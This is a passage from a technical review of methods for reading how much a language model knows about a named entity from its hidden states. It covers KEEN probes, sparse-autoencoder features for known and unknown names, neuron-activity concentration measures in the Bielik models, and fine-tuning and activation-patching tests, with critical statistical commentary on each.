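Trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the result, especially with few entities. Brzezinka measured this in the first Bielik study, which had 42 names per group. He shuffled the labels so there was nothing to learn, then picked the best layer again for each shuffle. One shuffle in 20 still gave an AUROC of at least about 0.70 to 0.74. KEEN avoids the problem by fixing the depth in advance. Researchers who search for the best layer should choose it using development entities and report results on others.

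### Last entity token or prompt end

KEEN's prompt ends with the entity's name, so the last entity token is also the last token of the prompt. Gottesman and Geva's experiments therefore can't show which position is better to probe. They use the last entity token because no earlier token can reflect the whole name.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons for using the prompt end when the prompt is a question:

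- The hidden state there can draw on every token of the prompt.
- After the last layer, it determines the probabilities of the first answer token, so any property that a linear probe finds there is also available to the step that chooses the answer.
- The model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe can't pick up clues from the answer itself.

The first two are arguments for predicting one answer. The third applies equally to the last entity token.

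The information that reaches the end of the prompt also depends on how the model produces its answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares LLaMA 3 8B's hidden states at that position for correct answers, wrong answers that draw on the entity, and wrong answers that have little to do with it. From the middle layers on, the hidden states within each of the first two groups grew apart as information about each entity arrived. Those for the unrelated wrong answers stayed close together because the shared wording of the prompt dominated them. A probe at the end of the prompt can therefore detect fairly easily whether the model is using its information about the entity, but this doesn't show whether the answer will be right.

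The hidden state at the end of the prompt also reflects the question, so it is suitable for scoring how much the model knows about an entity overall only if every entity gets the same question. In Brzezinka's studies, only the name and, for cities, the question word vary.

A probe trained at one token position should not be used at another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), linear probes trained on the last token of a text separated concepts less well when researchers applied them to every token and kept the highest score. The researchers didn't train probes on all the tokens, so the result doesn't show that other tokens carry less information. It does mean a KEEN probe would need retraining before anyone ran it over every word of a document.

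### The sigmoid and the squared error

Gottesman and Geva first tried a linear map without a sigmoid, but its scores tended to cluster narrowly around 0.5. They mention this in a footnote without figures, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the sigmoid rather than from how they trained the probe. A plain linear map can be fitted exactly with a formula, which avoids gradual training that might stop too soon.

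A probe that minimises squared error normally bunches its scores somewhat around the average, because scores near the average give the smallest expected error when the evidence is weak. The standard deviation of the best linear predictor equals the labels' standard deviation times the correlation between the predictor and the labels. With a correlation of 0.64, the scores should therefore spread only 64% as widely as the labels. The sigmoid has the separate advantage of keeping every score between 0 and 1.

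KEEN's squared error gives every entity the same weight, whether its label comes from 2 questions or 12. Labels from 12 questions are much more reliable, so weighting each entity by its number of questions would be reasonable.

### Other features from the same pass

Gottesman and Geva also trained the same kind of probe on two other vectors from the same token: the outputs of the last layer's attention and feed-forward sublayers. Earlier detectors of wrong answers had used similar features. The table gives the correlations with the share of questions the model answered correctly, including two variants that use the model's vocabulary.

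| Features | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Vocabulary projection | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Vocabulary projection, 50 tokens | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Last attention output | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Last feed-forward output | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

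Hidden states beat the attention output by 0.04 to 0.08 and the feed-forward output by 0.09 to 0.14. We would expect this, since a sublayer's output is only one of the many additions that make up a hidden state. However, the comparison also varies the layers, because the hidden states come from three layers at three quarters of the depth and the sublayer outputs come from the last layer only.

### What the probe costs

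Estimating an entity's score with the probe takes one forward pass plus a multiplication that adds almost no computation. Asking the model directly takes about 5.3 questions per entity, and each answer takes one to five forward passes, one per token. Gottesman and Geva therefore estimate that asking takes 5.3 to 27 times as much computation as the probe. The gap would be much wider for a model that writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before each answer.

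This figure covers only the use of a finished probe. To label the training and development entities, the model first had to answer 15,327 questions. Counting those answers and one pass for each of the 2,778 entities, the probe saves compute overall only after about 4,200 new entities if each question takes one pass, or about 3,100 if each takes five. For a developer who wants to check a few hundred entities once, asking the questions takes less compute and is more accurate. The probe makes sense for a system that constantly has to handle new names.

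The probe's larger advantage may be that, once trained, it doesn't need reference answers. Testing a model directly requires knowing the right answers, which limits it to entities in a database such as Wikidata. The probe can score any name, including the many people and places that no database covers, though those scores are harder to check without reference answers.

### Projecting hidden states into the vocabulary

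The weights of a KEEN probe are hard to interpret because the individual numbers in a hidden state have no obvious meaning. Gottesman and Geva built a second version that is easier to interpret because each weight corresponds to a token, such as "Senator". For each of the three layers, they apply the conversion that the model normally uses after its last layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They rescale and average these scores as before and train the probe on them. A positive weight raises the knowledge score when the hidden state favours its token, and a negative weight lowers it.

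The conversion only re-expresses the hidden state, so it adds no information about the entity, and it is linear apart from one normalisation step. Unsurprisingly, the two versions perform almost identically, but converting means the probe needs 30,000 to 50,000 weights.

To shorten the list, Gottesman and Geva took the 50 tokens with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trained a new probe on those alone. The correlation falls by 0.04 to 0.07 in GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models and by 0.10 or 0.11 in the two LLaMA 2 models and Vicuna, so their description of the performance as comparable is generous for some models. In four of the six models, the 50-token probe does slightly worse than the probe on the last attention output. Still, 50 numbers out of tens of thousands keep most of the signal. The full hidden state is the better choice for estimating knowledge, though the 50-token version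 is useful for inspecting a probe.

These are some of the influential tokens:

| Model | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | "Senator", "Players", "Quantum", "nationality", "investments" | "circadian", "AMPK", "lys", "16", "jo" |
| Vicuna 13B | "athlet", "kick", "developer", "GitHub", "Movie" | "sle", "hurt", "Circ", "adow", "istol" |

Gottesman and Geva suggest that the positive tokens mark clusters of knowledge, such as politicians, athletes and films, and that the negative ones, often numbers, abbreviations and word endings, mark gaps in it. They argue that the hidden state of a little-known entity contains less information and so favours less meaningful tokens. As evidence, they report that entities whose questions the model always got wrong tended to rank the negative tokens above the positive ones, while entities whose questions it always got right tended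 to do the opposite. They also list entities with high scores for a positive token, whose accuracies are 0.15 to 0.55 above the model's average. For example, the Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team, score 0.97 for "athlet" in Vicuna, which answered all the questions about them correctly.

The ranking comparison confirms that the tokens carry a signal but doesn't show what it is. A simpler explanation for many of the positive tokens is that they indicate the type of entity. "Movie" suggests that the entity is a film, and films come with easy questions, such as what genre they are, which country they come from and whether they are in colour. A probe could therefore give "Movie" a positive weight even if the model knew no more about films than about anything else. The listed films have above-average accuracy, but that average covers all entities, so the comparison can't separate greater knowledge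 from easier questions. A better test would be whether a higher score for "Movie" still goes with higher accuracy among films alone.

The examples also suggest that the tokens reflect an entity's topic more than the model's knowledge of it. *Chariots of Fire*, a film about runners, scores 0.84 for "athlet", and *Moneyball*, a film about baseball, scores 0.76 for "Players" in Pythia.

The idea of holes has weaker support. "Circadian" and "AMPK", an enzyme that regulates energy in cells, are specific biology terms and hardly suggest missing content. Individual weights are also unreliable when a probe has tens of thousands of them and only 2,223 training entities. Many different sets of weights would fit about equally well, and weight can shift between correlated tokens without changing the scores. Researchers could test this by training several probes on different samples of entities and keeping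 only the tokens that turn up every time. Until someone does, the token lists are useful as hints about which types of entity the probe favours, but developers shouldn't choose new training data based on them alone.

### Newer probe designs

Most changes to the recipe in 2025 and 2026 come from researchers who predict whether a single answer will be right. Their methods would need a label for each entity to estimate how much a model knows about it.

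Mrykhin and Malykh make the most substantial change to the ordinary probe with their prompt embedding probes. They insert a few extra embeddings (input vectors) that correspond to no word, run the model on the lengthened input, and apply a linear map and a sigmoid to one hidden state, as in an ordinary probe. Training adjusts the inserted embeddings and the probe's weights together, while the model stays frozen. With 5 inserted embeddings and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, training adjusts 24,577 numbers, compared with 4,097 for an ordinary linear probe. The inserted embeddings work like a learned instruction, leading the model to compute something that makes wrong answers easier to detect.

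On trivia questions, this method raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.762 to 0.856 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 0.755 to 0.868 in the 32-billion-parameter one. These probes read the hidden states after the model had answered. When the new probe read them before the answer, it still beat an ordinary probe that read them afterward in 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset.

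Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh chose the best layer for the ordinary probe but used one fixed regularization strength. The probe's AUROC on trivia fell slightly as the models grew, from 0.766 to 0.755, even though larger models have longer hidden states that can hold more information. This suggests overfitting, which stronger regularization might have reduced.

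The method also takes longer to train than an ordinary probe, which can train in minutes on saved hidden states, because learning the embeddings requires running the language model again at every step. Training took about 85 minutes of processor time for trivia with the 8-billion-parameter model and about 27 hours for mathematics with the 32-billion-parameter one. The inserted embeddings change the hidden states, so a good result shows what the model can compute when prompted in the right way, and the same information may not be present when a user asks an ordinary question. The gains were largely confined to the kind of question used in training. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two datasets and tested on the third, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63.

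A probe can also combine hidden states from two positions. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a model working on a problem can ask a teacher model questions. A probe on the hidden states from both before and after a question predicted the final result better than a probe on either state alone. For factual questions, the equivalent would be to join the hidden state at the last entity token to the one at the end of the prompt. This needs no extra forward pass, but it doubles the number of probe weights. It would suit predictions about a particular question better than a score for the entity, because the prompt-end state would change with every question.

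*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) adds a safeguard that would transfer easily to names. A probe at the prompt end predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, but the length of the prompt alone gave 0.657. To stop the probe from relying on length, the researchers fitted a straight line on the training tasks for each number in the hidden state and subtracted its prediction:

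$$h'_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the intercept and slope for the $j$-th number. For a KEEN probe, $n$ would be the number of tokens in the name, since the rest of the prompt never changes. Unusual names tend to split into more tokens, so without the subtraction a probe could treat a long name as a sign that the model knows little. The subtraction removes only linear effects of length, so a probe could still use a sharp difference between one-token names and all others.

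## Reading familiarity from single features and from how concentrated the activity is

Researchers train a KEEN probe on thousands of entities after measuring the model's accuracy on each. Two other readouts don't need this training. One uses a single internal feature that is active mainly on names the model knows, or mainly on names it doesn't. The other measures whether activity is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. Both measure familiarity, so neither gives a knowledge score directly, and both still need some labels.

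### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a hidden state

A model represents far more properties than its hidden states have numbers, so each number helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable property, such as text about basketball. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 numbers, while SAEs for the Gemma 2 models commonly have 16,000 to a million features per layer.

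For a hidden state $h$, the SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues used compute

$$a(h) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(hW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = a(h)W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The first step takes a weighted sum of the hidden state for every feature and sets it to zero unless it exceeds that feature's threshold in $\theta$. With a threshold of 2, a sum of 1.5 becomes 0 and a sum of 3.1 stays at 3.1. In the second step, each active feature adds its own fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

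$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(h) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Training requires no labels, only the model's hidden states on ordinary text. After training, researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at what activates it.

### Finding features for known and unknown names

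Ferrando and colleagues applied SAEs to the hidden state at the last entity token, using the known and unknown players, films, cities and songs described earlier. For feature $j$ and entity type $t$, they defined a separation score:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

Here $f$ is the share of known or unknown entities on which the feature is active. A feature active on 60% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.55 for players. The score for a known-entity feature is the known share minus the unknown share.

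Some features separate only one type of entity, so the researchers judged each feature by its worst type and picked the one whose worst score was highest:

$$\text{unknown-entity feature} = \arg\max_{j}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$$

A feature scoring 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs would rank below one scoring 0.5 on all four. The search covered every layer but excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, since those would not be specific to names.

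In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Features in earlier layers separated the groups less well and were more tied to one type of entity. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, which also fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that probes for real and invented names do best just before the middle of Pythia models. Small changes to a famous name can activate the unknown-entity feature, as in "Michael Joordan" or the film "20 Angry Men".

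As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The last column below is calculated from their figures and would be higher if any song activated both features.

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active | Neither active, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% | 11% |

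The features respond in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity feature fails to activate for between a quarter and a half of the songs. Some of these failures may be reasonable, because a new song can share its title with an older one. Still, an inactive unknown-entity feature is weak evidence that the model knows a name.

A simpler explanation is that these features mark how predictable a token is, since the last token of a famous name is easier to guess from the tokens before it than the last token of an obscure name. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text. They found correlations of at most 0.067 between a feature's activation and the probability the model had given the token, which they took as evidence against this explanation.

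For the known-entity features in the Gemma models, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a feature that is rarely active can't correlate strongly with anything unless the difference is huge. Treating a feature as simply on or off, and active on a share $p$ of tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{p(1-p)} \times d$$

where $d$ is the difference in average token probability between active and inactive cases, in standard deviations. Gemma 2 2B's known-entity feature is active on 0.6% of tokens, so a correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. For Gemma 2 9B it is about 0.7. The same calculation gives almost no difference for the unknown-entity features in the two Gemma models, so predictability is a poor explanation for those.

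### What the features do to attention

We have more reason to trust a familiarity signal if the model uses it when recalling facts. Ferrando and colleagues examined two of the attention heads that fetch attributes in Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the one in layer 18 promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the one in layer 20 promoted "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

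Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the hidden state at the last entity token weakened this attention, even for names the model knew. Adding the known-entity direction to unknown names increased it. The same directions also change how often chat models refuse to answer.

To see whether any feature would have this effect, they compared each top feature with ten random SAE features from the same layer, using 100 prompts. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than the random features in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B did so in nine. The rule for picking features therefore doesn't always find the one with the strongest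 effect on recall, because it considers only how well a feature separates known from unknown entities.

### A feature for uncertainty about the answer

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether a particular answer will be right. They read these just before the answer, at a formatting token that follows the user's question, and left out questions that the model refused. For each feature they compared its average activation before correct and incorrect answers using a t-statistic:

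$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{correct}} - \mu_j^{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_j^{\text{correct}})^2/n^{\text{correct}} + (\sigma_j^{\text{error}})^2/n^{\text{error}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and $n$ is the number of answers. They again chose the feature that scored highest on its worst entity type. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model with 18 layers, the best feature at layer 13 separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on test questions. This result excludes basketball players because the model refused nearly all questions about them.

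On ordinary text, the feature activates in passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general. Like other readouts taken after the question, it is a signal about one answer rather than the entity as a whole.

### Whether single features beat plain probes

Before thresholding, an SAE feature is a linear function of the hidden state, like a linear probe. With enough labelled examples of the right kind, a probe can learn the same direction or a better one. SAE features could still do better when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when the test cases differ from the training cases.

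Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then chose again after adding probes that used up to 128 SAE features. An SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average AUROC on test data. SAE probes gave no meaningful gain even with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced groups. They did no better than ordinary logistic regression when the researchers flipped some training labels at random, and often did worse on eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

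In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) include a test closer to entity familiarity. They first trained detectors of whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On new questions, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and a linear probe about 0.9. They then used the same features and probe to tell celebrities such as Gerard Butler from unknown names, in prompts asking whether the model knew the person's age. The probe did badly, but a few of the top features did fairly well.

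This is some evidence that single features can carry over to other datasets where a probe doesn't, but finding them is difficult. An earlier layer had good features for celebrities, but the search on reading questions missed them. Researchers needed labelled celebrity examples to find them, and they could have used the same examples to train a probe for that task. Combining several features improved accuracy on reading questions but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

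*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares several readouts on 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, a separation score of $s = 0.88$. If we use only whether the feature is active, its AUROC is $(1+s)/2 = 0.94$. A linear probe reached 1.000 from layer 5 onwards.

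However, the invented names, such as a country called Norlandia, were easy to spot. The length of the name's input vector, measured before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the cases correctly. A test this easy can't show which method would work best on plausible names.

*HalluSAE* (2026) reports that SAE features have an advantage in detecting hallucinated answers and hold up better than raw activations when the subject matter changes. These results concern answers a model has already written, so they don't contradict the tests above. The plain probe is the better default for estimating familiarity from a name, and SAE features are more useful for studying how the model uses the signal.

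SAE features don't remove the need for labels either. Ferrando and colleagues had to question the model about thousands of entities and sort them into known and unknown to compute a separation score. Choosing a feature doesn't involve fitting weights, so fewer entities might be enough, but with tens of thousands of candidate features, some will separate known from unknown entities in a small set by chance. The uncertainty feature instead needs each answer labeled as correct or incorrect. Turning any of these features into a knowledge score would also require measuring the model's accuracy on some entities.

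### Measuring how concentrated the activity is

Training an SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute, whereas measures of concentration need only simple arithmetic on values the model already computes. These values are the neurons inside a feed-forward sublayer, the intermediate results it computes before writing its output back to the hidden state. In his first study of the Bielik models, Brzezinka tested whether recalling a familiar entity activates a few neurons strongly, while an unfamiliar name produces activity spread over many.

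Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$. Its share of the total squared activation is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy are then

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Concentrated activity gives a high IPR and a low entropy, and 1/IPR can be read as the effective number of active neurons. With four neurons, the results are as follows:

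| Activations | Shares | IPR | Effective neurons | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.39 |

Doubling every activation changes none of these results, because the measures depend only on how the activity is distributed.

Brzezinka took the measurements at the prompt end. At the name itself, a rare string of letters could produce unusual activity whether or not the model knows the entity. He computed both measures in every layer and reported the best layer for separating 42 famous from 42 fabricated Polish athletes. These are the AUROCs:

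| Bielik model | IPR | Entropy | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.991 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| 7B | 0.914 | 0.957 | 0.990 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.896 | 0.997 |

The better of the two measures reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, though which one was better depended on the model. Choosing the best layer explains little of this result. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure on half of the names and tested them on the other half, the average AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97. For cities, writers and musicians, the better measure reached 0.95 to 1.00.

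The measures did less well in Google's Gemma-4 models, which are not specialised in Polish. The measures averaged 0.83 over the four domains in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger. They were weakest for athletes and musicians, whose fame is mostly limited to Poland. This supports the idea that the measures reflect what a model has learned, because a person famous in Poland may be unfamiliar to Gemma.

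The entropy of attention weights, which measures how spread out attention is, separated famous from fabricated athletes with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.99 when averaged over the heads in a layer. No small group of heads accounted for this. When Brzezinka ranked individual heads in each domain, only one or two were in the top 20 for all four domains. Ferrando and colleagues found particular heads that fetch attributes, which is consistent with this result because a change in a few heads can affect many others in later layers.

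### Sensitivity to clipping

A few neurons in a language model can have activations far larger than the rest, whatever the input. These would dominate both measures, so Brzezinka lowered any activation above the 99th percentile to that percentile. This clipping can change the result a lot. In the four-neuron example, lowering the largest activation from 3 to 2 raises the effective number of neurons from 1.7 to 2.6.

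Brzezinka tried other clipping levels in the 1.5B model on an earlier version of the athlete list, choosing the best layer each time:

| Clipping level | IPR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| 99th percentile | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.836 | 0.890 |
| No clipping | 0.889 | 0.905 |

The signal is present at every clipping level, but the level used in the study gives the highest figures. Results for a fixed layer vary much more with clipping. At layer 22, which gave the 1.5B model's main result, the entropy's AUROC was 0.73 without clipping and 0.51, close to chance, with clipping at the 95th percentile. Anyone reusing a layer number from this study would also need to use its clipping rule.

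### A harder test

Separating famous names from invented ones is an easy task. Brzezinka's second study tested 320 entities per model, of which 240 were real and covered the full range of popularity and 80 were fabricated. The AUROCs for telling real from fabricated were much lower for concentration:

| Model | Concentration | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.746 | 0.934 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.657 | 0.871 |
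| Qwen3 14B | 0.666 | 0.859 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.707 | 0.903 |

Much of the drop probably comes from the obscure real entities, which can be nearly as unfamiliar to the model as invented ones. Concentration is one overall property of the activity, while a probe can weigh every number in the hidden state separately and pick up smaller differences. Even a classifier given only the letters of the name scores 0.79, higher than concentration scores in any of the four models. Concentration looks useful for picking out very familiar names but is a poor substitute for a probe across the whole range.

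### Which direction means familiar

The first study reports each result as the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. The figures therefore show that concentration differs between famous and fabricated names, but not which group has more concentrated activity. The more concentrated group could also differ between layers.

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder inputs gave more concentrated hidden states, the opposite of the pattern Brzezinka set out to test. They measured concentration as the share of squared activation in the largest 10% of values in the final layer's hidden state, at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, concentration correlated with the difficulty level of mathematics problems at more than 0.89, although individual examples were noisy. In a small model trained from scratch on artificial facts, hidden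 states first became more concentrated and then spread out again as the model mastered its training data, which suggests that familiar inputs end up with more widely spread activity.

These experiments didn't compare known and unknown names, and they measured the final hidden state instead of neurons in earlier layers, so both patterns could hold in the same model. Still, their results mean that nobody can assume in advance that concentrated activity indicates a familiar entity.

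For this reason, concentration is only partly an unsupervised method. Computing it takes no labels, but the 32 layers of the 1.5B Bielik model and the two measures give 64 combinations to choose from, and for each one a high value could indicate either familiarity or unfamiliarity. In his second study, Brzezinka chose among such combinations by comparing fabricated names with the most-viewed tenth of the real entities. Such labels require only lists of names, without questioning the model. They are enough for a rough familiarity check, but estimating how many questions a model will answer correctly still requires measured accuracy for at least some entities.

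## How well the estimates match the model's answers

Knowledge scores agree with measured accuracy fairly well over a large group of entities, but only roughly for any one of them. KEEN's correlations with accuracy on the 694 test entities run from 0.58 to 0.68. (One sentence of the paper gives the lower end as 0.60, but its table has 0.58 for LLaMA 2 13B.) Gottesman and Geva also published average squared errors. The square root of these gives a typical error on the same 0-to-1 scale as accuracy:

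| Model | Typical error, hidden states | Typical error, last attention output | Typical error, last feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.23 is slightly more than one question out of five. Hidden states have clearly higher correlations than the attention output, but in most models their typical error is only about 0.01 lower. In Pythia 12B, the attention probe has the smaller error despite its lower correlation (0.60 compared with 0.64). This can happen because the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best correlation, and correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. A linear rescaling of the hidden-state scores would reduce their typical error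 to 0.22 or less.

For biographies, where the target is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, the correlation was 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. The correlation was almost as high using Vicuna's attention output (0.65) but much lower using its feed-forward output (0.49). These results are less certain than the ones for questions. The published p-values imply a test set of about 40 people, although a fifth of the 500 people in the dataset would be 100. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.44 to 0.81, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for a correlation of 0.64 on 694 entities. We therefore can't conclude that biographies are easier to predict than answers to questions.

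### What a correlation of 0.64 means for one entity

With a correlation of 0.64, a straight line through the scores accounts for 41% of the variance in measured accuracy. Its typical error is at most 23% smaller than if we predicted the average accuracy for every entity. The scores are more useful for ranking entities. If scores and accuracies both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the higher-scoring of two random entities also has the higher accuracy about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

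The model's accuracy can differ widely between entities with the same score. In Gottesman and Geva's results for LLaMA 2 7B, the probe gave *Reds*, *The Natural* and "Beck" a score of 0.48. The model answered 86% of the questions about *Reds* correctly, 63% of those about *The Natural* and 44% of those about "Beck". Some of this variation is noise, since each percentage comes from only a handful of questions.

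The scores also cover a narrower range than the accuracies. In Gottesman and Geva's plot, entities with accuracies between 0 and 0.5 mostly had scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and many with accuracies near 1 had scores well below 1. The researchers suggest that capturing the full variation may require more complex predictors.

However, a probe that minimises squared error should do this even if its design is ideal. For the best linear predictor, the average score of entities with accuracy $y$ is

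$$E[\text{score} \mid y] = \bar{y} + r^2 (y - \bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average accuracy and $r$ is the correlation. Vicuna 13B has an average accuracy of about 0.45 and a correlation of 0.60, so $r^2$ is 0.36. Entities that it always answers correctly should score 0.45 + 0.36 × 0.55 = 0.65 on average, and entities that it never answers correctly should score 0.29.

These scores can still be good forecasts. Perfect measured accuracy is often partly due to luck in which questions were asked, and the probe can't predict that luck from a name. If the probe is well calibrated, entities that score 0.65 should have an average accuracy of about 0.65. A probe this uncertain will rarely produce scores near 1, so a search for well-known entities needs a lower cutoff.

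### When fine-tuning changes what a model knows

Gottesman and Geva changed what LLaMA 2 7B knew, because tests on a fixed model can't show whether the score depends on the model's knowledge or on some permanent property of the name. They picked 20 entities from the test set, retrieved paragraphs from each one's Wikipedia page, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each entity's paragraphs. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, in this case less than 0.5% of the total. They trained each copy for 100 passes through its text.

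After each fine-tuning run, the researchers measured accuracy and computed scores for the studied entity and for 256 others, using the probe trained on the original model without adjusting it. On average, accuracy on the studied entities rose by 0.16 and their scores by 0.18. Fine-tuning doesn't change the spelling of a name or its page views, so neither can explain the higher scores, and the probe must have picked up a change in the model.

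The rise in scores after fine-tuning doesn't establish that the estimates reflect the new facts. After 100 passes over text about a person, the hidden state would probably mark the name as more familiar even if the text answered none of the test questions. Control models fine-tuned on text that mentions the name but omits the tested facts would separate the two explanations. The published changes are also averages over 20 entities, so they don't show whether the scores rose most for the entities whose accuracy rose most.

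The model's accuracy on the other 256 entities fell, as often happens after fine-tuning on a narrow topic, but their scores stayed about the same. (Gottesman and Geva write in their introduction that these scores tended to fall, which doesn't match their reported results.) Either the probe had stopped working for these entities, or the facts were still in their hidden states and the model had stopped giving them in its answers.

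### Recovering the lost answers

Gottesman and Geva tested the second explanation with activation patching, copying hidden states from one point in a model's computation to another to see how the output changes. They used a model fine-tuned on the Wikipedia page about Adil Shamoo. They selected 85 other entities that had at least five questions and whose accuracy had fallen while their score had not. Average accuracy on these entities had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49.

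In one test, they ran the fine-tuned model on a question and copied the hidden states at the name's tokens from an upper-middle layer (20 to 23) into layer 30, near the end of the network, skipping the layers in between. This raised accuracy by 0.24, almost to its original level. In another test, they copied the hidden states at every token into layer 30 of the original model, whose last layers then produced the answer. This raised accuracy by 0.27, fully restoring it.

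The results for individual entities are less even:

| Entity | Score before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Name's states moved up | Original last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander the Great | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The Deep | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Elena Romagnolo | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Charles V | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
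| Recovery | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

For 7 of the 18 entities that Gottesman and Geva list for the test with the original last layers, including Charles V and "Recovery", patching produced more right answers than the original model had given. This goes beyond restoring what fine-tuning had suppressed, and the grading rule may be responsible. A question counted as correct if copying from any one of the four layers gave the right answer, so the patched model had four attempts where the original had one. If each guess had a 10% chance of being right, four independent guesses would include at least one right answer 34% of the time. The true recovery is therefore probably smaller than the averages suggest. But lucky guesses alone can't easily explain a recovery in accuracy from zero to 0.71, as happened for "The Deep".

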